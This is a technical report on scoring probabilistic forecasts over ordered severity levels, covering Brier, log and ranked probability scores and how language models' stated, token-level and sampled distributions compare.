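# Eliciting and Scoring AI Models' Uncertainty over Ordered Outcomes

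## Ordered outcomes, probability distributions and scores

Many questions about risk have ordered answers. The harm from an accident, a storm, a drug's side effects or a fault in an AI system may be negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. Statisticians call such an outcome ordinal, meaning that it falls in one of several categories with a fixed order but no agreed distance between them. A forecaster rarely knows in advance which category it will be, but can express that uncertainty as a probability distribution, which gives each category a probability so that they total one. The forecaster may be a person or a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. Once the outcome occurs, a formula called a scoring rule assigns the forecast a score.

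### One scale and two forecasts

A severity scale is an ordinal scale of how bad a harm is. Its categories are called levels and are numbered from the mildest upward. The table gives a five-level scale and two forecasts, A and B, of the harm that an event will cause.

| Level | Harm | Forecast A | A: at or below this level | A: above this level | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
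| 2 | Minor | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Substantial | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Severe | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Catastrophic | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The fourth column gives the cumulative probabilities of A, which are running totals: 0.20, 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The last total is always 1, so a five-level forecast has four informative totals, one for each cut-point between neighbouring levels. One minus the cumulative probability at a level is the exceedance probability, the chance that the harm will be worse than that level. Subtracting neighbouring totals recovers the original forecast (0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 for severe harm).

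Each cut-point corresponds to a yes/no question, but the answer to any one of them leaves out most of the forecast. For the question of whether the harm will be severe or worse, forecast A gives 0.15 + 0.05 = 20% and forecast B gives 0.00 + 0.20 = 20%. But B makes a catastrophe four times as likely as A does, which matters a great deal when deciding how much to spend on preventing one. Asking only about catastrophe would show that difference, but not that B also makes negligible harm twice as likely.

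### Why the numbers 1 to 5 are only labels

A binary scale has two values, such as harm and no harm. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts. The gap between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius is the same as the gap between 15 and 20, so an average temperature is meaningful. An ordinal scale has more than two values in a known order, but it doesn't define the sizes of the steps between them. For example, nobody has established that the step from severe to catastrophic harm is as large as the step from negligible to minor harm.

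Averaging the level numbers assumes that the levels are equally spaced. With the labels 1 to 5, forecast A has a mean of 2.55 and forecast B a mean of 2.30, so A looks worse. If each level is instead ten times as bad as the one below, the levels can be numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the mean is about 683 for A and about 2,013 for B, so B looks worse. Both numberings preserve the order of the levels. The cumulative probabilities are the same under either numbering because they depend only on that order.

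Leaderboards that rank language models often average ratings on scales such as 1 to 10, which wrongly assumes that the scores are equally spaced. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as interval data in this way can systematically reverse estimated effects, and that collecting more data does not help. It proposes a statistical model that estimates the thresholds between neighbouring scores without assuming equal spacing, and also estimates how strict each judge is.

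### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule takes a forecast and the outcome that occurred and returns a number. Conventions differ on the sign, but in most of the recent literature, and in the rest of this report, the number is a penalty, so lower is better.

Some plausible penalties give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0.7 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.42. Claiming certainty by reporting 1 lowers the average to 0.30, because the penalty is then 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3.

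Squaring the distance fixes this. The expected penalty for reporting a probability q becomes 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)² and is smallest when q is 0.7. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Language model evaluations can also create improper incentives. According to a theoretical analysis by Kalai and colleagues, cited in Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), marking answers simply right or wrong rewards models for guessing when they are unsure.

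Glenn Brier proposed the squared penalty in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. They credit the other classic rule, the logarithmic score, to I. J. Good in 1952. Both are still used on large public forecasting sites, the Brier score on Good Judgement Open and the logarithmic score on Metaculus.

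### The Brier and log scores of forecast A

For an outcome with several categories, the Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, written as a 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for all the others. If the harm turns out to be severe, A scores

0.20² + 0.30² + 0.30² + (0.15 − 1)² + 0.05² = 0.945.

This sum ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). With only two categories, it is twice the squared penalty of the previous example because it counts the same error once for each category. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the category that occurred, here −ln 0.15 = 1.90. Machine-learning papers call it the negative log-likelihood.

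| Harm that occurs | A: Brier | A: log | B: Brier | B: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0.845 | 1.61 | 0.500 | 0.92 |
| Minor | 0.645 | 1.20 | 0.700 | 1.20 |
| Substantial | 0.645 | 1.20 | 1.100 | 2.30 |
| Severe | 0.945 | 1.90 | 1.300 | infinite |
| Catastrophic | 1.145 | 3.00 | 0.900 | 1.61 |

For comparison, a forecaster who puts 0.20 on every level scores 0.80 and 1.61 whatever happens.

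In the row for minor harm, both forecasts get the same log score because both gave that level 0.30. The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining 0.70 was spread, and it penalizes B more because B put 0.40 on one wrong level. In the row for severe harm, B's log score is an infinite penalty because B gave that level zero probability, and good scores on later forecasts cannot offset it.

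Both rules are strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, and conclude that the choice of rule has to fit the use.

For a severity scale the choice matters because neither rule depends on the order of the levels. If the outcome is catastrophic, rearranging A's other four probabilities to give (0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.05) leaves its scores unchanged at 1.145 and 3.00. Yet the new forecast puts twice as much probability on severe harm, the level next to catastrophic, and most people would call it the better warning. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software library for grading forecasts, has a starker example with three categories. When the third occurs, a forecaster who was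 certain of the first and one who was certain of the second get identical scores. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives this insensitivity to order as its reason for grading ordered labels with the ranked probability score instead. That score sums squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, and *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) lists it beside the other two as a standard strictly proper rule.

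### Calibration and coherence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, a catastrophe follows about 5% of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, answering correctly on 79% of the questions for which it reported a confidence of 100.

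Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The probabilities of the five levels must add up to one, and "severe or worse" can never be less likely than "catastrophic". Someone who knows nothing about the outcome can still be coherent by giving every level a probability of 0.20, which is why *Beyond Calibration* (2026) treats coherence as a separate question.

### Three ways of reading a distribution from a language model

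Asking is almost the only way to get a probability distribution from a human forecaster, but there are three ways to get one from a language model, and they can give very different numbers.

**The stated distribution** is what the model writes when asked for a probability for every level. It takes one call and only ordinary text access. The answers usually need some cleaning. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, asked three times, averaged the answers, rescaled those that did not add up to one and discarded the unusable ones. The best-known weakness is that models overuse a few round numbers. Across six models, Dai and Wang found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all confidence reports on a scale from 0 to 100, and that no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Those reports were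 single confidence figures attached to answers, and the problem may be somewhat milder for a distribution over five levels. But a model that moves in steps of five points cannot forecast a 1% chance of catastrophe, because its smallest nonzero probability is 5%. The scale is part of the cause, since every model Dai and Wang tested monitored its own accuracy better on a scale from 0 to 20.

**The token-probability distribution** uses the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every candidate. An evaluator can present the five levels as options 1 to 5, read off the unrounded probabilities of the five digits and rescale them to sum to one. This requires access to the token probabilities, which providers of the leading commercial models have been restricting. Hsiao (2026), in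 *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left OpenAI's GPT family. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) then found that requesting them from OpenAI's Astra produced an error. Where token probabilities are available, they tend to be far too concentrated. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, although the same models could write it down correctly.

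**The sampled distribution** is the frequency of each level among a model's answers when the evaluator asks the same question many times, requesting a single level each time. This works with any model but needs many calls. Kambhatla and colleagues used five per question, so the estimated probabilities could only be multiples of 20%. Even if a model sampled faithfully from forecast A, which gives catastrophe a 5% chance, five answers would include no catastrophe 77% of the time. With 200 answers, the standard error on that 5% is still about 1.5 percentage points.

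The worse problem is that models do not draw faithfully from a distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to draw from a distribution much like A, (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), and got the same option in almost all of 200 calls. Eight wordings of the request all failed, including step-by-step instructions for a sampling procedure. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions (A and B are 0.35 apart). The sampled answers had an average error of 0.43 or more over five test distributions, compared with 0.03 when the model described the distribution in a single call.

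Jang and colleagues trace much of this mismatch between describing and sampling to the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers published every stage, the sampling error rose from 0.24 for the raw model to 0.44 after the final stage. GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites later work that found the same mismatch in frontier models.

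In direct comparisons, distributions that models state are usually more accurate than those read from token probabilities or built from repeated samples. Meister and colleagues asked models to reproduce how groups of people had answered survey questions. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated the distribution and 0.550 when they read it from the token probabilities. Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.363. Flattening the token probabilities with a standard correction reduced the error to 0.273, so they did hold information but were badly scaled. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found stated distributions generally more accurate than sampled ones across nine behavioural tasks. Kambhatla and colleagues found exceptions on one of their three surveys. Overall, their stated distributions agreed with the human answers 80% of the time, against 64% for sampled ones,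 but this gap almost disappeared after they corrected both with a regression fitted to known answers.

These comparisons are limited because nearly all of them use something that already exists, such as the bias of a coin or the spread of opinion in a population, whereas a forecaster's uncertainty about one future event can't be looked up. A stable answer doesn't show that the stated probabilities are right, either. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models state probabilities over large sets of choices, including 300 airports. Each model's favourites stabilised within a few repetitions, but they differed between models, even between different sizes of the same model.

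## The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score (RPS) takes account of the order of the levels because it grades the running totals of a forecast instead of its separate probabilities. For a forecast over K levels with cumulative probability F_k at level k, and an outcome at level y,

RPS = Σ (F_k − 1[y ≤ k])², summed over the cut-points k = 1, …, K − 1.

The term 1[y ≤ k] equals 1 if the outcome is at or below level k and 0 if it is above. Forecast A has the running totals 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. If the harm turns out to be substantial (level 3), the four indicators are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and A scores

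0.20² + 0.50² + (0.80 − 1)² + (0.95 − 1)² = 0.3325.

A perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible score is K − 1, which is 4 here, and a forecaster gets it by being certain of one end of the scale when the other end occurs.

| Harm that occurs | A: RPS | A: Brier | A: log | B: RPS | 0.20 on every level: RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0.9325 | 0.845 | 1.61 | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Minor | 0.3325 | 0.645 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
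| Substantial | 0.3325 | 0.645 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Severe | 0.9325 | 0.945 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Catastrophic | 1.8325 | 1.145 | 3.00 | 1.93 | 1.20 |

A's worst Brier score is 1.8 times its best, while its worst RPS is 5.5 times its best, because a catastrophe lies far from the levels where A put most of its probability. The forecast of 0.20 on every level has a Brier score of 0.80 whatever happens, but its RPS is better when the outcome falls in the middle of the scale than at either end. The RPS also differs between the two warnings that had the same Brier and log scores. If a catastrophe occurs, rearranging A's probabilities to (0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.05) lowers its RPS from 1.8325 to 1.47.

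In the last row, where a catastrophe occurs, B does better than A on both the Brier score and the log score, because B gave catastrophe a probability of 20% and A only 5%. But A has a slightly better RPS, because B also put 70% on the two mildest levels, against A's 50%. This is one example of the RPS's weakness on rare levels, which several alternative scores are designed to correct.

### Strict propriety

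Suppose the true distribution is G, with cumulative probabilities G_k. At cut-point k the indicator is 1 with probability G_k, so the expected squared error is

G_k(1 − F_k)² + (1 − G_k)F_k² = (F_k − G_k)² + G_k(1 − G_k).

Summing over the cut-points gives the expected score:

expected RPS = Σ (F_k − G_k)² + Σ G_k(1 − G_k).

The forecaster has no influence over the second sum. The first sum is zero only if F_k = G_k at every cut-point. Subtracting neighbouring cumulative probabilities recovers the separate probabilities, so this happens only if the forecast is G. The RPS is therefore strictly proper, and misreporting worsens the expected score by exactly Σ (F_k − G_k)². Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, split the expected score the same way for numerical outcomes. They described one term as rewarding honesty and the other as rewarding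 expertise or sharpness, meaning how concentrated the distribution is.

If A is the true distribution, a forecaster who reports A has an expected score of 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.0475 = 0.6175. A forecaster who reports B instead has an expected score of 0.72. The gaps between the two sets of running totals are 0.20, 0.20, 0 and 0.15, and the sum of their squares equals the difference in expected score, 0.1025.

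The same formula gives the expected penalty for estimating a distribution from repeated answers. The running totals of the frequencies in m draws from A differ from A's own by chance, which adds 0.6175/m to the expected score. With five draws, the expected score is 0.741. A model that sampled perfectly from the true distribution A but answered only five times would therefore do slightly worse, on average, than one that stated the wrong distribution B.

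The honest score of 0.6175 also measures A's uncertainty. B's honest score is 0.77, so B is the more uncertain forecast by this measure. The Brier score ranks A as more uncertain (0.755, against 0.70 for B) because it ignores the distance between the two mildest levels, where B puts 0.70, and catastrophic harm, where B puts 0.20.

### Cut-points, distances and losses

Each term of the RPS is the squared penalty for one yes/no question. When the outcome is level 3, A's penalties are 0.04 for its 80% on "worse than negligible", 0.25 for its 50% on "worse than minor", 0.04 for its 20% on "worse than substantial" and 0.0025 for its 5% on "worse than severe". *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the RPS as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. A two-level scale has only one cut-point, so the RPS is the ordinary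 squared penalty for a yes/no forecast.

Matheson and Winkler turned this into a game in which an experimenter secretly picks a cut-point and pays the forecaster according to the probability stated there. A forecaster who doesn't know which cut-point will count should be honest at all of them. Matheson and Winkler preferred paying the average over every cut-point, because then the payment doesn't depend on which one is picked.

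The same number also comes out of a calculation with distances. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

RPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average and the distance between two levels is the number of cut-points between them. For A with an outcome at level 3, the average distance from the outcome is 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.95. Half the average distance between two draws is 0.6175, and 0.95 − 0.6175 = 0.3325.

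Subtracting half the forecast's own spread keeps the score proper. Suppose the penalty were only the average distance from the outcome. A forecaster who believes A would then expect a penalty of 1.235 for reporting A and 0.95 for claiming certainty of level 3, so misreporting would give the better score. The subtraction lowers the expected penalty for the honest report to 0.6175 and leaves the other at 0.95, because a forecast of certainty has no spread.

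*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) obtains the Brier score by changing the distance to 0 for identical categories and 1 for any two different ones. For A and level 3, this gives 0.70 − 0.3775 = 0.3225, which is half of the Brier score of 0.645 in the table. The RPS differs only in that some wrong levels are further away than others.

Descriptions of the RPS differ on whether that addition assumes equal spacing. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, note that a penalty that grows linearly with distance implies an interval scale. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* presents the score as tailored to outcomes that can be ranked but whose differences cannot be quantified. Both descriptions are partly right. Renumbering the levels changes neither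 the running totals nor the RPS, but the sum gives every cut-point the same weight, so confusing negligible with minor harm is penalized as much as confusing severe with catastrophic harm. Matheson and Winkler's version lets the experimenter choose the weights, and is equivalent to the RPS when they are all equal.

A third calculation shows what equal weights mean for people who use the forecast. Suppose each user watches one cut-point and can take a precaution against harm above it. The precaution costs a fraction c of the loss it would prevent (the cost-loss ratio), and the user takes it if the forecast probability of harm above the cut-point exceeds c. Compared with perfect foresight, taking a needless precaution wastes c, and omitting a needed one wastes 1 − c. If the users at a cut-point have ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average waste is half the squared error there.

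When the forecast is A and the harm is substantial, users watching for anything worse than negligible harm saw a probability of 80%. Those with ratios above 0.80 took no precaution and regretted it, so the average waste across all users at that cut-point is 0.02. The average waste at the other three cut-points is 0.125, 0.02 and 0.00125. The total is 0.16625, half of A's score of 0.3325.

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit Mark Schervish with this way of comparing forecasters. The Brier score corresponds to a uniform distribution of cost-loss ratios across users, and the log score to a density of 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts far more weight on ratios close to 0 or 1. The uniform distribution is a questionable model of people who guard against disasters, because a precaution against a catastrophe often costs very little compared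 with the loss, yet only 1% of users in a uniform distribution have ratios below 0.01.

### Epstein, Murphy and the normalised score

The American meteorologist Edward Epstein published the score in 1969 in a three-page note in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*. His starting point was close to the account of precautions and losses: *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), a conference talk on the score's history, traces its origins to utility theory, which judges a choice by how much its consequences are worth to the person choosing. Epstein's formula, as Williamson and colleagues reproduce it, looks quite different from the modern one:

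S = 3/2 − Σ [F_k² + (1 − F_k)²] / (2(K − 1)) − Σ |i − y| p_i / (K − 1).

The middle term sums over the K − 1 cut-points and measures the spread of the forecast. The last term sums over all K levels i, with their probabilities p_i, and measures the forecast's average distance from the outcome. Epstein's score runs from 0 for the worst forecast to 1 for the best. For A and level 3 it is 1.5 − 0.3456 − 0.2375 = 0.9169, which equals 1 − 0.3325/4. Epstein's score is always 1 minus the ratio of the modern score to the number of cut-points.

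Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, followed with a note on the next pages of the same volume. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* cites this note for the score's strict propriety. In 1970 Murphy published a comparison of the RPS with the Brier score, which meteorologists then called the probability score, and in 1971 he published another note on the RPS.

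*On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (2011) draws every possible forecast over three categories as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one category, and the score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the category that occurred. Under the RPS, the triangle has a right angle at the middle category, two short sides of length 1/√2, and a long side of length 1 between the extremes. A certain forecast therefore gets a penalty of ½ if it is wrong by one category and 1 if it is wrong by two. Under the Brier score, all three sides are equal, so the penalty is the same in both cases.

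Those penalties of ½ and 1 come from a version of the score that divides the sum by K − 1, which is common in recent work. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) uses this version to grade sports forecasts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also uses it, and mentions a claim that the RPS favours symmetric forecasts. The normalised score lies between 0 and 1. A's score becomes 0.233 for negligible harm, 0.083 for substantial harm and 0.458 for a catastrophe. The scoringrules documentation gives the sum without dividing it, as does the formula at the start of this section.

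Normalising doesn't change which forecast scores better on a single scale, but it matters when averaging over questions with different numbers of levels. If every level is equally likely and a forecaster gives them equal probabilities, the expected plain score is 0.25 on a yes/no question, 0.80 on a five-level scale and 1.65 on a ten-level scale, so a mixed average depends mostly on the long scales. After normalisation, the scores are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18. Published RPS values are therefore hard to interpret without the convention and the number of levels.

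### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average score combines several qualities of a forecaster, which we can separate by grouping the events that received the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster issued A for 100 events and B for another 100, with the following results.

| Forecast | Stated totals at levels 1 to 4 | Observed totals at levels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A (100 events) | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 |
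| B (100 events) | 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 |
| All 200 events | | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

The average RPS over the 200 events is 0.66625, and it splits into three parts:

average RPS = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.02625 − 0.06 + 0.70.

**Miscalibration**, which meteorologists call reliability, is the squared gap between the stated and observed totals. It is 0.0225 for A and 0.03 for B, with an average of 0.02625. Catastrophes made up 10% of the events in each group, so the 5% stated for A was too low and the 20% stated for B was too high.

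**Resolution** is the squared gap between each group's observed totals and those of all 200 events. It measures how well the forecaster separated events that turned out differently, and it lowers the score. A forecaster who gives every event the same forecast has a resolution of zero.

**Uncertainty** depends only on the events. It is Σ H_k(1 − H_k), where H_k are the observed totals for all events. *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* describes it as the expected score of a forecaster who always issues the overall frequencies.

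The split is useful because its parts are reduced in different ways. Replacing A and B with the frequencies observed after each of them would lower the score to 0.64 without any new knowledge about individual events. Lowering it further would require distinguishing better between events. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score.

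Small groups make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. If A were perfectly calibrated, the observed totals after n events would still differ from the stated ones by chance, and the measured miscalibration would average 0.6175/n. With ten events that is 0.062, more than twice the figure in the table, where A really is miscalibrated. Most sets of forecasts also contain few exact repeats, so an analyst has to group similar forecasts, and the three parts then depend somewhat on the grouping.

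### Skill scores

A raw RPS of 0.67 says little unless one knows how hard the events were to predict. A skill score compares it with the score of a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − RPS of the forecast / RPS of the baseline.

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that scores the same as the baseline, and negative for a worse one. Weather forecasters usually use climatology, the frequencies in past records, as the baseline, as does Tippett (2008) in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*. For the 200 events above, the forecaster's skill against the overall frequencies is 1 − 0.66625/0.70, or about 5%.

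Even a good forecaster can get a small value like this. If A is the true distribution, the best possible expected score is 0.6175, while the forecast of 0.20 on every level has an expected score of 0.69. The best achievable skill against that baseline is therefore about 10.5%.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses this measure in the AI Weather Quest, a public contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Under the rules in ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, entrants spread their probability over five ordered categories that occurred equally often in past weeks, and a forecast of 20% for each has a skill of zero. The phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that travels around the tropics, have no natural ranking, so ECMWF grades forecasts of them with a Brier skill score instead.

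Beating the baseline at such a range was hard. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that 42 teams took part in the first six months, but only five models had positive skill at both ranges between September and November 2025, and seven between December and February. The leading entry, MicroDuet, used machine learning to correct the output of ECMWF's physics-based model and significantly outperformed that model on temperature, pressure and rainfall at both ranges. The best model trained only on past data made few significant gains except on rainfall.

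The RPS is proper, but a skill score computed for a single event can reward hedging, a problem Murphy examined in a 1973 article. Such a score divides the forecast's RPS by the baseline's RPS, which depends on the outcome. If the baseline puts 0.20 on every level, its RPS is 0.40 when the harm is substantial and 1.20 when it is catastrophic, so errors count a third as much for a catastrophe as for substantial harm. A forecaster who believes A maximizes the expected average of these single-event skill scores by reporting roughly (0.10, 0.29, 0.44, 0.15, 0.02). This raises the expected skill from 0.12 to 0.16 and halves the stated chance of a catastrophe.

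Pooling nearly removes the incentive. One sums the forecast's scores and the baseline's scores over all events before dividing, so no single outcome has much effect on the denominator. ECMWF does this when it combines the results of a whole competitive period, reasoning that averaging the weekly skill scores may not give the most meaningful comparison.

### The continuous ranked probability score

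Some harms come as numbers, such as deaths or dollars lost, and then there is a possible cut-point at every value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum by an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x. Matheson and Winkler derived the CRPS by letting the secret cut-point of their game range over the whole number line. They wanted to fix a defect in the existing rules for numerical forecasts, which depended on the probability density at the exact value that occurred and not on how much probability lay nearby. While finishing their paper, they learned that Brown had found an apparently equivalent rule in a different way. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as the most popular score for numerical quantities in meteorology, and some researchers now use it to grade language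 models' numerical forecasts.

The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast. For a forecaster who gives a single number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome, so single-number forecasts can be compared with full distributions. Suppose one forecaster says a loss will be exactly $5 million and another spreads the probability evenly between $0 and $10 million. If the loss is $4 million, the first scores $1 million and the second about $0.93 million. If it is $9 million, the first scores $4 million and the second about $2.43 million.

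When the levels of a severity scale are ranges of a measurable quantity, the RPS and the CRPS can weight errors differently. For example, a scale might have cut-points at losses of $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. The RPS weights each cut-point equally. The CRPS gives the range from $100 million to $1 billion a hundred times the weight of the range from $1 million to $10 million, because it is a hundred times as wide, so errors about very large losses dominate the average. Applying the CRPS to the logarithm of the loss gives these ranges equal weight, because the cut-points are then equally spaced. The RPS on the five levels is a coarse version of that score.

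## Other proper scores for ordered outcomes

The plain RPS weights every cut-point equally and measures errors in percentage points, so a 4.5-point error in a cumulative probability adds the same expected penalty whether the true probability is 5% or 50%. Strict propriety requires neither choice, and both work poorly for rare catastrophes.

### The cost of understating a rare catastrophe

Suppose the true chance of level 5 is 5%, and a forecaster states 0.5% but gets every other cumulative probability right. The expected RPS worsens by (0.05 − 0.005)² ≈ 0.0020. It would worsen by the same amount if the forecaster's only error were stating 54.5% at a cut-point where the true probability is 50%. Hardly anyone would act differently on 54.5% than on 50%, but underestimating the chance of a catastrophe tenfold could easily lead someone to skip a precaution.

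The binary log score, which is the log score applied to one cut-point's yes/no question, separates the two errors. Understating the catastrophe worsens the expected score by

0.05 ln(0.05/0.005) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.995) = 0.071,

while stating 54.5% for a true 50% costs 0.004.

The difference arises because each score implies a different distribution of users. A forecast of 0.5% misleads only users whose cost-loss ratio lies between 0.005 and 0.05, and they make up 4.5% of a uniform population. The log score's density of users is about 101 at a ratio of 0.01 and 4 at a ratio of 0.5.

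Both scores need many events to reveal the error. If two forecasters are identical except that one gives the catastrophe a 5% probability and the other 0.5%, the gap between their average scores reaches two standard errors after about 375 events under the squared error and about 207 under the log score. About ten of those 207 events would be catastrophes.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that an average CRPS gives more weight to observations with large uncertainty, which can lead to unintuitive rankings. An average RPS likewise depends mostly on questions whose cumulative probabilities are near 50%.

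### Weights on the cut-points

The simplest change is to give each cut-point its own weight:

weighted RPS = Σ w_k (F_k − 1[y ≤ k])².

Misreporting worsens the expected score by Σ w_k (F_k − G_k)², so the score is strictly proper if every weight is positive. If some weights are zero, the score is still proper, but misreporting at those cut-points doesn't affect it.

Equal weights aren't fully neutral, because their effect depends on how finely the designers divided the scale. If the designers split minor harm into two levels and A gives each 0.15, the scale gains a cut-point among the mild harms. A's RPS for a catastrophe then rises from 1.8325 to 1.955, although its forecast of serious harm hasn't changed.

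*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) suggests a simple choice of weights when it is hard to quantify how much each error matters. Each cut-point's weight is one divided by the frequency with which outcomes exceeded it during a fixed past period. If past harms exceeded the four cut-points 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time, the weights are proportional to 1, 1.75, 3.5 and 7. With these weights, A scores 0.04 + 0.4375 + 0.14 + 0.0175 = 0.635 if the harm is substantial and 9.035 if it is catastrophic.

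When a catastrophe occurs, the plain RPS ranks A slightly ahead of B. These weights reverse that order, and B now scores 7.74. If the other cut-points have weights of 1, any weight above about 1.37 on the last one puts B ahead.

Weighting a cut-point scales its penalties, but the score still penalizes overstatements and understatements of the same size equally. With a weight of 7, stating 0.5% for a catastrophe whose true probability is 5% adds a penalty of 0.014, and so does stating 9.5%. Matching the log score's penalty of 0.071 for the understatement would take a weight of about 35, which would raise the penalty for stating 9.5% to the same level.

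The same idea works for numerical outcomes, where the weight becomes a function inside the CRPS integral. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes R software that computes weighted versions of the CRPS and the log score, so an evaluator can focus on outcomes such as very large losses.

### Adding up log scores

Replacing the squared error at each cut-point with the binary log score gives the cumulative log score:

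cumulative log score = −Σ ln P_k,

where P_k is the probability that the forecast put on the side of cut-point k where the outcome fell. scoringrules lists it as the ranked logarithmic score. Each term is strictly proper for its own yes/no question, so the sum is strictly proper for the same reason as the RPS.

If the harm is substantial, A put 0.80, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 on the correct sides of the four cut-points and scores 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 1.19. If it is catastrophic, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and A scores 5.52, with more than half of that coming from the last cut-point. B scores 4.93 in that case and again beats A.

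The cumulative log score can still be infinite, but less often than the ordinary log score. When severe harm occurs, B's ordinary log score is infinite, but its cumulative log score is 3.55 because B put some probability on both sides of every cut-point. A forecaster who gives catastrophe 0% still gets an infinite penalty if one occurs. This is a practical problem with language models that round to multiples of five, so evaluators who use this score need to announce a minimum probability before asking for forecasts.

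### Distance and locality

In 1970, Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein defined distance exactly and presented a family of strictly proper scores sensitive to it. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) restates the definition. One forecast is more distant from the true level than another if its running totals are at least as high at every cut-point below that level and no higher at every cut-point above it, with at least one total different. Moving probability towards the true level can then turn the more distant forecast into the closer one. A score is sensitive to distance if the closer forecast always scores better.

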